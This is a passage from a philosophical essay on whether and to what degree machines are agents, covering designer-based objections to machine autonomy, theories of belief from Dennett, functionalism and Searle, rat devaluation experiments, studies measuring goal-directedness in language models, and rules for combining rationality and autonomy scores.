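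The claim about reward functions needs more argument. A dog trainer may have a strict rule about when to hand out biscuits, but that rule is not one of the dog's desires. Similarly, a reward function shapes a robot's behaviour during training but need not be something the robot wants, and engineers can switch the reward off afterwards while the robot keeps operating. Hakli and Mäkelä can still say that training leaves the robot with *some* aims it can't give up, but they would need to show this for the aims the robot actually ends up with.

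### Are people any different?

Hakli and Mäkelä expect the reply that genes and upbringing program people as well. They answer that the kind of determination matters, since a person's character may have external causes without being the product of manipulation.

This answer is hard to reconcile with another part of Hakli and Mäkelä's view. They say their argument doesn't need the source of the robot's aims to be an agent, because Mele's idea of compulsion doesn't require one. Mele thinks Beth would also have lost her autonomy if she had walked through an electrical field that had the same effect as the brainwashing. But then evolution could compel people too. Nobody chooses to like sugar and salt, an example from Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*, and few people can rid themselves of the liking. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that not every unsheddable desire is compelled,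 but they would then have to explain what else compulsion involves, if it isn't interference by someone else.

The thesis takes the other option, that only other agents can undermine autonomy. It draws on the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who define the *causal source* of an action as the factor with the strongest and most reliable causal connection to it. Usually this is the person's own decision. According to the thesis, an agent is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the causal source of it. Beth is therefore autonomous after the electrical field but not after the brainwashing. Parents don't undermine their child's autonomy by conceiving her, because their decision to have a child does not reliably lead to any particular thing she later does. A designer's choices usually do reliably lead to what a machine does, so the thesis denies this kind of autonomy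 to all existing artificial systems. It allows for exceptions in principle, if something like evolution rather than the designer shaped the machine's aims.

This is a better account of why designers might matter, but what it implies about the chess program depends on what we want to explain. The designers' choices best explain why the program plays to win, but they don't explain well why it moved a knight on the twentieth turn. With the same designers and intentions, it would have moved something else if the opponent's bishop had been one square to the left. The thesis replies that the details of what a designed agent does also trace back to its design. But a child's actions also trace back to her conception, and the thesis rightly doesn't treat that as a reason to deny her agency.

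Mele is more lenient towards designed agents than Hakli and Mäkelä are. In another of his stories, the goddess Diana assembles a fertilised egg so that the resulting man, Ernie, will do a certain thing thirty years later after deliberating rationally. Mele thinks anyone who believes people can be free in a deterministic world should regard Ernie as free and responsible. Unlike Beth, Ernie had no earlier values for anyone to override. Gudmunsen's *Designing responsible agents* (2025) goes further than the thesis and argues that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility.

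Loh reports that Misselhorn early on rejected the argument from history altogether, treating how an agent came by its reasons as secondary. Loh's comparison of programming with upbringing is limited, because a child can argue with her parents, who have to work with wishes she already has, while a programmer can set a machine's aims before it has anything to resist with. The comparison also seems to understate the seriousness of what happened to Beth.

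But Beth's case supports Loh's point if the question is only whether she is acting. On the morning after the brainwashing, Beth gets up early, walks to her office and starts work on a paper. The dean has wronged her, and perhaps she isn't responsible for neglecting her friends, but she is still acting, unlike an object sliding down a tilted table. So the argument from history may show that engineered agents lack a demanding kind of autonomy, but it doesn't show that they aren't agents. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that robots are capable of goal-directed action, and direct their argument at responsibility.

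### Acting under supervision

Nyholm also accepts that some machines are agents but denies that they act on their own. He distinguishes increasingly demanding forms of agency by what an agent can do, rather than by its mental states. Basic agency is pursuing a goal while responding to the surroundings, as a robot does when it searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. Principled agency is doing this while following rules. Supervised agency adds an authority who can take over. Responsible agency requires the ability to understand criticism and either defend one's actions or change them.

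An automated car has the first three kinds of agency, but only in road traffic. It finds its way to a destination, keeps to traffic law and defers to a driver who can take over or to engineers who update its software. It can't discuss whether it should have braked earlier, so it doesn't have responsible agency.

To explain why the car doesn't act independently, Nyholm compares a girl playing with her toys while her parents watch her with a boy raking leaves because a parent told him to, while that parent makes sure he does it properly. The girl started playing because she wanted to, but the boy is serving a goal that somebody else set. Nyholm therefore calls her activity individual agency and his a collaboration, even if he does most of the raking. He thinks automated cars and military robots are like the boy. A passenger chooses the car's destination, lawmakers and designers choose its rules,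 and officers choose a military robot's objectives.

This version of the designer objection is more plausible than Wolf's because it accepts that the machine does something, as any collaborator must. Nyholm's view is also compatible with Misselhorn's claim that the machine makes the decision in the situation, just as the boy decides which corner of the garden to start in even though he didn't decide that it needed raking.

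However, Nyholm uses the word "supervision" too broadly. A passenger with her hands near the wheel is supervising the car, but engineers who study its journeys and send out new software a month later are controlling its future behaviour, not overseeing the turn it is making now. In that case, the collaboration explains where the car's goals and rules came from, but the car makes the turn without help. Nyholm also accepts that people could lose control of a machine entirely, and he doesn't apply his account to such cases.

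### What evidence would separate the positions?

We can test the claim that the designers choose a machine's actions by changing its situation while their intentions stay the same. The machine passes if its actions change too. Chess programs have already passed this test, but a music box would fail because it plays the same tune in every situation.

The claim that robots can't shed their aims can also be tested. Suppose engineers train a delivery robot to value speed, then show it that its speed is frightening elderly pedestrians and give it the means to change its own training. If it slows down only while someone reminds it, it still has the old aim. If it retrains itself so that it no longer values speed, and the change lasts, the aim was not unsheddable in Mele's sense. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that a deeper aim, such as a concern for pedestrians, led the robot to retrain itself, and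 that engineers had supplied that one. But the mercenary's unease about killing must also have come from somewhere.

The relevant evidence for Nyholm's view is who sets the machine's goals, who can stop it and what it does if nobody gives it a task. *Agential autonomy*, a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, means that external factors don't completely determine what an agent does. *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* suggests that a robot could have a functional version of it by changing its internal states without an outside stimulus. An alarm clock also does this, so starting without a prompt proves little. The evidence would be stronger if the delivery robot, left without orders, noticed ice blocking a ramp, began to clear it and fetched a better tool when the first one broke. Critics would still ask whether anyone had trained it to look for such jobs.

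The robot's behaviour couldn't settle all of the disagreement. Imagine two physically identical robots, one built in a factory and one assembled by lightning in a scrapyard. They would pass and fail the same tests. According to *Artificial Moral Agency*, only the factory robot's history counts against its autonomy. On Mele's account of compulsion, both robots would lack autonomy if they couldn't shed their aims, and on the view that Loh reports, the difference in origin is secondary. Anyone assigning blame for an accident has good reason to ask about the factory. But if we only want to know whether a robot is doing something or something is happening to it, it's hard to see why the answer should differ between the two.

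## Does acting for reasons require real beliefs and desires?

Suppose a delivery robot clears ice from a ramp. On the standard theory, it acts for a reason only if it wants something and believes that clearing the ice will help achieve it. Perhaps no machine wants or believes anything. Davidson held that nothing without language has beliefs, but that test no longer obviously excludes machines, since some now write fluently. Three other views of belief lead to different conclusions. For Daniel Dennett, whether a machine has beliefs depends on whether ascribing them helps to predict its behaviour. For functionalists, it depends on the causes and effects of the machine's inner states. John Searle requires a kind of meaning that he thinks no program can supply.

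### Predicting behaviour from beliefs

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the *design stance*, we assume that the thing will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do what serves those wants in light of those beliefs.

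We can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight by assuming that it knows it would lose a rook and doesn't want to. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in many cases by attributing beliefs and desires to it really is a believer.

Dennett does not attribute beliefs and desires to a thing when the intentional stance gives us no new power to predict it. Without this restriction, his view would seem to count too many things as having them. We could say that a lectern stands still because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, or that a rock rolls downhill because it wants to, but neither description helps us predict anything new.

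Whether the stance is useful also seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer doesn't need it for a thermostat. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who wouldn't need it for us, because they could predict everything we do from physics. Dennett replies that if they calculated each movement separately, they would still miss what different movements have in common. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with many different movements of his fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond in the same way to all of them. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

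Misselhorn reads Dennett as an instrumentalist, for whom talk of beliefs is just a useful strategy and the machine might as well be a black box. Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* gives this reading some support, quoting his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs. But in *True Believers* Dennett argues that success in prediction limits what can be inside the box. A simple thermostat has a state that we might call the belief that the room is too cold. If we connected the same device to a water tank, the state would be about the water level instead. But if we give the thermostat eyes that can see people shivering, teach it that Winnipeg is cold in December, and have it buy its own fuel, it will need a much more complicated interior, and its states will become very hard to interpret as being about anything but heating.

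Dennett's view suits a graded account of agency, because belief becomes richer as the connections multiply. It is less helpful for distinguishing the two robot vacuums that spare ladybirds. One spares them because it represents the value of animal life, and the other because a sensor stops it in front of red things with black spots. Dennett could say their behaviour would differ if we put a red button with black spots on the carpet. But if they behaved the same way in every situation, he would have to treat them alike.

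### States with the right causes and effects

Functionalists can distinguish between the two robots, because they identify a mental state by what causes it and what it causes in turn. On the simplest version, machine functionalism, a table describes the mind completely. Each line of the table has this form:

*If the machine is in state Sᵢ and receives input Iⱼ, it emits output Oₖ and goes into state Sₗ.*

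A drinks machine that charges two coins per drink can be in one of two states. In S₁, a coin produces nothing and moves the machine to S₂. In S₂, a coin produces a drink and moves the machine back to S₁. S₂ is whatever state makes the next coin release a drink, whether the machine is made of gears or microchips. Similarly, the belief that it is raining is whatever state is typically caused by rain and leads people who want to stay dry to take an umbrella.

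Functionalists disagree about how much detail to include in the causal role that defines a belief. Some define the role by common sense, others by scientific psychology, possibly down to the level of neurons. A machine could meet the first definition but not the second. Jerry Fodor also required thoughts to have parts. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and he explained this by supposing that we think in structured symbols, a "language of thought". A table that lists each thought as a single unit doesn't explain why people who can think one can also think the other.

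Engineers have built systems on roughly functionalist lines. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff 1995) describes the belief-desire-intention model and an air-traffic system based on it that was being tested at Sydney airport. The system's *beliefs* store information about the likely state of the world, such as the wind. Its *desires* are its objectives, which can conflict, as when it has to land two aircraft a minute apart and also make the most of the runway. Its *intentions* are its currently chosen course of action. It needs intentions because the wind may change while it is calculating. Reconsidering everything at each step would waste time, but never reconsidering would leave it following outdated plans.

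Suppose the system intends to land a flight at 19:00 and learns that the headwind has grown stronger. One pass through its cycle might go like this:

1. It updates its beliefs about the wind and works out that the aircraft will be late.
2. It generates options, such as asking the pilot to fly faster, shortening the route or giving the landing slot to another aircraft.
3. It compares the options with its objectives and selects the shorter route.
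4. It adds the shorter route to its intentions.
5. It carries out the next step by sending the pilot an instruction.
6. It checks for new events, drops any intention that it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil, and starts again.

Designers can also choose how firmly the system sticks to its intentions. Rao and Georgeff call an agent blindly committed if it rejects any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its plan. A single-minded agent drops the plan if its beliefs change, and an open-minded one also drops it if its desires change.

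A component's name doesn't show what role it has, since a programmer can call any variable a desire. The variable has the role of a desire only if changing it changes the system's behavior in the right way. A system can also have states that play this role without a separate component for them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses simulated characters that run on a language model, one of which has the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The goal is a sentence in the character's initial description, but the characters consult their goals when deciding which new observations deserve attention.

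### The Chinese Room

Searle thinks a system could have all these inner workings and understand nothing. In a thought experiment he published in 1980, he sits in a room while people outside slide notes in Chinese under the door. He doesn't know any Chinese, but he has a rulebook that tells him which symbols to send back, and the rules are so good that his replies read like a native speaker's. Searle is doing by hand what a computer does when it runs a program, and he still doesn't understand the Chinese. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

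If Searle is right, the air-traffic system's record of the wind is about the wind only because people read it that way. In his terms, it has *derived intentionality*, like the words in a book, whereas a pilot's thoughts about the wind have a meaning of their own.

The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. No single brain cell understands English either, so perhaps the whole room, including the rulebook and Searle's notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that anything inside him that understood Chinese would have to be Searle himself. If we asked the memorised system in Chinese whether it understood the question, it would answer yes, and Searle's failure to understand the exchange would not show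 that the answer was false. The reply therefore blocks Searle's proof, but it gives no reason to think that anything in the room understands Chinese.

### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

Misselhorn argues that even if Searle is right, a machine can have states that work like beliefs and desires but lack consciousness and have only derived intentionality. She calls them quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, adapting a term from the philosopher Kendall Walton. A reader who weeps for Anna Karenina has what Walton calls a quasi-emotion, because she feels something like pity without believing that Anna exists. Unlike the reader's pity, a machine's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are not felt and qualify only because of how they function.

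Misselhorn's position falls between Dennett's and Fodor's. She thinks Dennett makes it too easy for a machine to be a moral agent, while Fodor makes it extremely difficult. She also thinks Dennett gives engineers little guidance in building such a machine because he ignores its inner states. In her view, the care robot that stops its reminders because they conflict with a patient's right to decide acts on a quasi-belief and a quasi-desire. These are enough for a lower grade of agency, though not for the kind people have.

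Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the same words differently. He says that language models have quasi-beliefs if we can interpret their behaviour as that of a believer. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that this is a stipulated definition, not a theory of belief. A quasi-belief in Chalmers's sense could therefore turn out to be a real belief. Misselhorn rules this out for her quasi-beliefs because she defines them partly by what they lack.

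Having quasi-beliefs may not be a lower degree of having beliefs. A thermostat's states might fall short of beliefs because they have too few connections to the world and to one another, in which case adding connections will bring them closer. But if they fall short because they have no meaning of their own, adding connections may not help at all.

### After the last human being

Misselhorn's example of a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help makes this problem worse. She considers this a basic form of moral agency. If humanity went extinct while the chatbot kept running, she says, the chatbot would no longer be a moral agent, because nobody would be left to give it that status or interpret the pixels on its display. The last surviving human, by contrast, would still be a full moral agent.

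In *Machine Ethics in Care*, Misselhorn (2024) says machines of this type are moral agents "only relationally and not intrinsically". She compares them to ChatGPT, which has never encountered an apple. Its statement that apples are healthy has meaning only because people have an established practice of using those words.

The example is persuasive partly because a chatbot produces text, and text without readers seems pointless. Suppose instead that a solar-powered robot vacuum with an ethics module is cleaning an empty house when the last person on Earth dies, at noon, on another continent. A minute later, the robot comes across a ladybird, registers that a life is at risk and steers round it. It spared another ladybird that morning for the same reason. If the robot stopped being a moral agent at noon, it did so without losing any of its capacities.

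Misselhorn could reply that a machine's moral agency is a status, not a capacity, just as a banknote would stop being money if everyone died, even though the paper stayed the same. This view is coherent, but it makes the robot's agency a different kind of thing from a spider's, not a lower degree of the same thing. A spider's walk across a table doesn't need anyone to interpret it. If machines have agency only because people grant it, we can't compare their level of agency with an animal's by comparing what each can do.

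She could also say that the robot loses only its *moral* status at noon and is still a simpler sort of agent. But she says its quasi-beliefs have only derived intentionality. If that disappears with the interpreters, so do all the robot's reasons, including its reasons for going back to the charger.

But derived meaning may not need living interpreters. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that derived meaning depends on an appropriate causal history. Suppose a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the copies still refers to Shakespeare, because it traces back to an author who was writing about him. By the same reasoning, the chatbot's words would still have meaning after everyone had died. Dennett would reach a similar conclusion, because the chatbot's behaviour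 would still be predictable from the intentional stance even with nobody there to predict it.

Lederman and Mahowald also doubt that everything a language model writes has only derived meaning. A model can make up a name for something new and keep using it, even though no earlier text used that name for it. The simplest explanation may be that the model has a limited form of beliefs and intentions. On a view like Dennett's, that would be evidence that the model does have them.

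Misselhorn's account would be better without her claim about extinction. She could say that quasi-beliefs depend on how a machine's states work and where their meaning came from, neither of which changes when the last person dies. The robot could then stay on the same scale as the spider.

### What rats do when food loses its value

If acting for a reason depends on how inner states work, we can look for signs of those states in behaviour. Psychologists do this with *outcome devaluation*, the lever-pressing test that underlies Dung's distinction between habitual and goal-directed control.

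*Investigating habits* describes an early version by Christopher Adams. He trained rats to press a lever for food, then put them off the food by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When he gave them the lever again, pressing it no longer produced anything, so the rats couldn't discover during the test that the lever led to food they now disliked. To press less, they had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

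The result depended on how long the rats had trained. After 100 rewarded presses, rats that had come to dislike the food pressed less, but after 500 they pressed about as much as rats that still liked it. By then, pressing had changed from a goal-directed action into a habit.

In a 1998 review, Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson combined this test with one in which pressing no longer makes food more likely. The first tests for something like a desire for the food, and the second for something like a belief that pressing produces it. According to *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, moderately trained rats readily adapt to both changes, while overtrained rats seem insensitive to both.

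Later experiments rule out simpler explanations, such as that a rat presses a lever less because it is full or unwell, not because it no longer wants that particular food. In *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*, a study of brain inflammation, rats learned to press two levers, each for a different kind of pellet. The experimenters then let them eat their fill of one kind. Rats in every group favoured the lever for the other kind, which fullness alone would not explain. In a similar test in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice could drink a flavoured liquid for 45 minutes before they got access to the lever. After limited training, they pressed significantly less if the liquid was the flavour they had been working for than if it was a different one.

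Failing the devaluation test is weaker evidence than passing it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that goal-directed actions can look like habits if an experiment doesn't make the outcome unattractive enough. People may keep responding because they still want the reward.

A rat that passes the test has states that represent the outcome and its value, and these states together guide what it does. This supports the view that rats act for reasons in an undemanding sense. Passing doesn't show that the rat is aware of its reason or could question it. Searle would not find the test convincing, since a short program that multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability would also pass.

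The experiments also show that we can't give a single answer to whether an animal acts for reasons, because the same rat may press the same lever for a reason early in its training and out of habit later. Someone who only watched it press for food it liked could not tell the difference.

### Looking for goals in language models

Researchers have tried to measure something similar in language models. In the spirit of Dennett, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing it pursues that goal as well as possible. This definition makes it hard to distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that has the goal but lacks the ability to reach it.

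Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They define goal-directedness as:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm. If the model reaches 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

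To find out what a model would achieve if it fully used its abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested those abilities separately. In the tower task, a model could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully in the full task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four main tasks, running each model 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks.

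Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. They all took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but did not take any more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

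The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The models ranked in a similar order across tasks, which suggests that the test measures a fairly stable trait. But it measures only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model that cuts corners may have another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short, and may be pursuing that one very well.

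Other tests change the goal during the task. *Technical Report* (2025) describes simulations in which language model agents had to switch between goals. The longer they had spent on a temporary goal, the further they drifted from their original one, and what they said about their goals generally matched what they did. The drift resembles the overtrained rat's behavior, but the cause may be different. A model's parameters usually stay fixed during a simulation, so it may simply be continuing the pattern in its record of its past actions.

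Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such test is objective. A mouse running through a maze towards some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and its route fits all three goals. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. This is too strong, because experimenters can replace the cheese with bread and see whether the mouse still runs. They will never rule out every possible description of its goal, but Dennett accepts that two interpretations can be equally good, and he treats how well each one predicts behaviour as a matter of fact.

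Researchers can also look inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids with walls to reach a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the grid did not significantly change its performance, but the model was easily distracted. When the researchers placed a key that opened nothing on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs.

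Arghal and colleagues then trained a small classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly and, on average, placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been heading sensibly for where it took the goal to be, like the woman who walks to a library that has closed. However, some of these moves will have fitted the map by chance, since there are only four directions.

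A functionalist needs more than this, because a system can contain information that doesn't influence what it does. A thermometer shows how warm a room is, but its reading may have no effect on the boiler. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to match a grid with the goal or the model in a different place. The model's choice of moves changed only when they altered all layers of the network at once, not single layers. If they could alter just the state that seems to represent the goal's position, and the model then headed for the new square, that state would be working as a belief about where the goal is. Searle could still deny that the state meant anything to the model.

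## How rationality and autonomy combine

Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate a grid. The model may have acted for a reason in a modest sense, but it headed for a goal only because the researchers had told it to. Whether it is a fairly good agent, a poor one or not an agent at all depends on how rationality and autonomy combine.

Rationality and autonomy might each add to agency independently. If so, a system that reasoned well would have some agency even if it had no autonomy.

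Agency might require both rationality and autonomy, as a rectangle needs both length and width to have an area. A system that reasons brilliantly but does nothing unless a person operates it would then not be an agent, and neither would a wind-up toy, which moves by itself but can't reason.

A third possibility is that one capacity is part of the other. Perhaps behaviour is self-initiated only if it comes from the system's own reasons. The toy would then lack autonomy as well as rationality, even though it runs across the floor without help.

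### What Misselhorn's texts support

In her 2022 chapter, Misselhorn quotes a definition in which "agent" stands for "two orthogonal entities", autonomous execution and domain-oriented reasoning. If the two are orthogonal, a system could gain autonomy without becoming any more or less intelligent. That independence is hard to reconcile with the idea that acting for reasons is part of autonomy. But the definition leaves open whether agency requires both capacities, since capacities that vary independently could still both be necessary.

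Misselhorn takes the definition from *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser 1996), which took it from a company's white paper on mobile agents, programs that can move from one computer to another. Franklin and Graesser's version has "concepts" where hers has "entities". "Concepts" makes better sense, since an agent isn't two things, but it also allows a reading that wouldn't suit her, in which "agent" is simply a word with two meanings. With either wording, one sentence borrowed from a software company is weak evidence of Misselhorn's own view.

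Misselhorn's statements suggest that agency requires both rationality and autonomy. In the chapter, she requires a certain amount of each. When she argues in the *Existenz* essay that a chess program is an agent, she points out that its makers can't predict or control its moves, which she wouldn't have needed to do if intelligence alone were enough.

However, her view that chance is no better for agency than determinism suggests a closer connection between rationality and autonomy. If being undetermined isn't enough to make a movement the agent's own, something else must do so, and the agent's reasons are the obvious candidate. This fits well with her early requirement that an agent have some control over what moves it.

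In a 2019 paper on robot ethics, Misselhorn also writes that a robot vacuum needs intelligence to find its way around and act independently. This may only be a practical connection. A robot with little intelligence soon gets stuck and needs help, but intelligence may still not be part of independence, just as height isn't part of weight even though tall people tend to weigh more.

On balance, Misselhorn's texts from 2022 on treat rationality and autonomy as separate capacities and require both. She also sets aside Kantian autonomy, in which self-government and reason are inseparable. Formosa and colleagues keep a similar connection at the top of their scale, since they think full autonomy requires critical reflection.

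### A planner with a loose cable

Rationality and autonomy together aren't enough for agency. Suppose a robot vacuum contains an excellent route planner, but a loose cable keeps the planner's decisions from reaching the wheels, which a timer drives in circles. The robot runs without supervision and reasons well about its domain, but it doesn't act for reasons. If somebody plugs the cable in, the planner starts to guide the wheels, and the robot becomes a modest kind of agent.

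Misselhorn's older name for the second dimension resolves this case. If rationality is the capacity to *act* for reasons, the robot with the loose cable lacks it, however good its planner is. But if the dimension is intelligence or domain-oriented reasoning, the planner counts towards it, and the account needs a further condition to connect the reasoning with the behaviour.

Dung connects rationality and autonomy through goals, because on his account a system has no autonomy unless it has goals of its own to pursue. This seems the best solution because autonomy then requires only a little rationality, and any further rationality can vary independently, so a cat can be highly autonomous without reflecting on anything.

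### Three invented systems

Even someone who has settled all this may be unable to say which of two systems is more of an agent. In the following invented example, each system has a score from 0 to 1 for rationality, followed by one for autonomy:

- A = (0.9, 0.3) plans very well but seldom starts anything.
- B = (0.5, 0.6) reasons moderately well and mostly runs its own affairs.
- C = (1.0, 0.0) reasons perfectly, but a person operates it at every step.

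None of them is at least as high as another on both dimensions. C has the most rationality and the least autonomy, B has the most autonomy and the least rationality, and A is in the middle on both. To rank them overall, we need a rule that merges the two scores into one:

| Merging rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | A, B, C |
| Average with autonomy counted twice | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.33 | B, A, C |
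| Product | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.00 | B, A, C |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.00 | B, A, C |
| Average, but zero if either score is zero | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.00 | A, B, C |

The *average* fits the view that each capacity adds to agency on its own, and it gives C a respectable score. Using it means assuming that a tenth of a point of rationality adds exactly as much to agency as a tenth of a point of autonomy. If we had measured autonomy from 0 to 2 instead, every system's autonomy score would double, which is equivalent to counting autonomy twice, and B would overtake A. Any of the three can come first, depending on the weights we choose. C leads if autonomy counts for less than a third as much as rationality, B leads if it counts for more than four-thirds as much, and A leads in between.

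The *product* suits the view that agency requires both capacities, because a zero on either makes the result zero. The ranking it gives depends heavily on where zero is set, though not on the size of the units, since doubling every autonomy score doubles every product. If we added 0.5 to every autonomy score, the products would be 0.72 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.50 for C, and A would lead. Nobody disputes where zero is for length, but Misselhorn's own texts leave it unclear whether a garden sprinkler on a timer has a little autonomy or none.

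With the *minimum*, a system has only as much agency as its weaker capacity allows. We have to be able to say that A's autonomy is lower than B's rationality, which is an odd comparison between different things. We also have to ignore any improvement in a system's stronger capacity. If A's rationality rose to 1.0, its product would rise to 0.30, the same as B's, but its minimum would not change.

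The last rule in the table gives no agency to a system that lacks either capacity, but it still ranks A above B. So the claim that agency requires both capacities excludes C but doesn't determine whether A or B has more agency.

A deeper problem is that the rankings can change with the scale used for rationality. Suppose another researcher squares all the rationality scores, so that A has 0.81, B has 0.25 and C still has 1.0. This changes the gaps between the scores but not their order. Yet the average now puts C above B, and both the product and the minimum put A above B. Unless we have some reason to prefer the original scores to their squares, we can't learn much about the systems from any of these rankings. If autonomy already includes some rationality, the average also counts that part twice.

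### Does "more of an agent" mean anything?

We can sometimes say that one system is "more of an agent" than another without justifying a merging rule. If we add a fourth system, D = (0.4, 0.2), A and B both score higher than D on both dimensions. Every rule in the table therefore ranks them above D, even if we square the scores. For this comparison, we only need to know the order of the systems on each dimension.

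Dung defines "more agency" overall as a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked. He notes that a speaker may instead have just one dimension in mind. Someone who says that a dog has more agency than a chess program may mean only that the dog starts more things by itself.

A partial ordering ranks fewer pairs as the number of dimensions grows. If scores were random and the dimensions were independent, one member of a pair would be ahead on every dimension half the time with two dimensions, but only one time in sixteen with Dung's five. The true proportion is probably higher because real capacities tend to occur together, as in the robot vacuum that needs intelligence to work alone, but many of the comparisons people care about will still be unranked.

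We can rank a few more pairs by making weak assumptions about the weights. For example, a weighted average puts A above C as long as autonomy counts for more than a third as much as rationality.

It can also be reasonable to choose a rule for merging rationality and autonomy to suit a particular purpose. The decathlon's official tables convert hurdles times and javelin distances into points so that there can be a winner, and nobody thinks they reveal exactly how much athletic ability a performance shows. A regulator deciding which machines to inspect first could similarly adopt a rule for scoring agency, but she should state its purpose.

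### One word for several things

Another objection is that rationality and autonomy are different things, and that people who grade agency have put them under one word. Franklin and Graesser give this objection some support. They compare ten definitions of an agent from computer science and suspect that each grew out of the examples its author had in mind. One definition, that agents are programs that hold dialogues and negotiate, seems to have almost nothing in common with most of the others. Formosa and colleagues similarly distinguish basic, autonomous and moral agency.

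The objection is strong if each capacity adds to agency on its own, because it is then unclear why anyone should add them up, but it is much weaker if the capacities have to work together. The robot vacuum's planner and wheels could each work perfectly while the cable was loose, but they had to be connected for the robot to go round the chair because the chair was in the way. It is useful to have a word for what that connection makes possible. "Agency" may still have other meanings, so anyone who defends degrees of agency should say which meaning they are using.

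### Is agency a natural kind?

A natural kind is a category that exists whether or not anyone has a use for it. All gold consists of atoms with 79 protons, for example, and this explains much of how gold behaves. "Vegetable", by contrast, is a category that exists because it is useful to cooks. A sceptic may think agency is more like "vegetable", so that how much agency a spider has, like how much of a vegetable rhubarb is, depends on what we use the category for.

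If the sceptic is right, there is probably no correct rule for combining rationality and autonomy to discover. People once judged how hot something was by touch, and physicists later found a single quantity that thermometers measure. If a similar quantity lay behind rationality and autonomy, we could find out how much each counts, but nobody has found such a quantity.

But the objection doesn't affect the dimensions themselves. Whether a rat presses a lever because it still wants the food is a matter of fact, even if "agent" is a category people made up. Dung defends his account as useful, and stays neutral on whether its usefulness is evidence that it captures the nature of agency or whether usefulness is all we should ask of it.

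Franklin and Graesser tried to classify agents by natural kinds. Their tree first divides agents into biological, robotic and computational ones, because even young children distinguish living things, artefacts and abstract concepts. This puts a bacterium in the same group as a human being, and a computer virus in a different group. The tree shows what sort of thing each agent is, but little about how it acts.

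They also classify agents by features, treating each feature as a dimension. By their definition, every agent responds to changes, controls its own actions, pursues goals and runs continuously. Five further features, such as learning and communicating, vary from one agent to another. If each of the five is either present or absent, there are 32 possible classes of agent. We can use these classes without assuming that the boundaries between them exist in nature.

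Franklin and Graesser accept that their definition will fail in borderline cases, since they think only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries. But some cases are clear. A schoolteacher is an agent. A payroll program usually isn't, because it runs once and stops, and its output normally doesn't affect what it senses later. A spell checker that corrects mistakes while somebody types might be an agent, but doubts about that case are no reason to doubt that the teacher is one.

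Being a borderline agent is different from having a little agency. A man may be borderline tall even if we know his exact height. Similarly, we could know exactly what a spell checker can do and still hesitate to call it an agent.

### Comparing agents without an ideal

Scores from 0 to 1 may suggest that a perfect agent could exist at (1, 1) and that everything else falls short of it. Many philosophers study agency this way, describing an ideal agent and treating real agents as defective versions of it. Millgram (2019) recommends giving up the ideal altogether in *Bounded Agency*.

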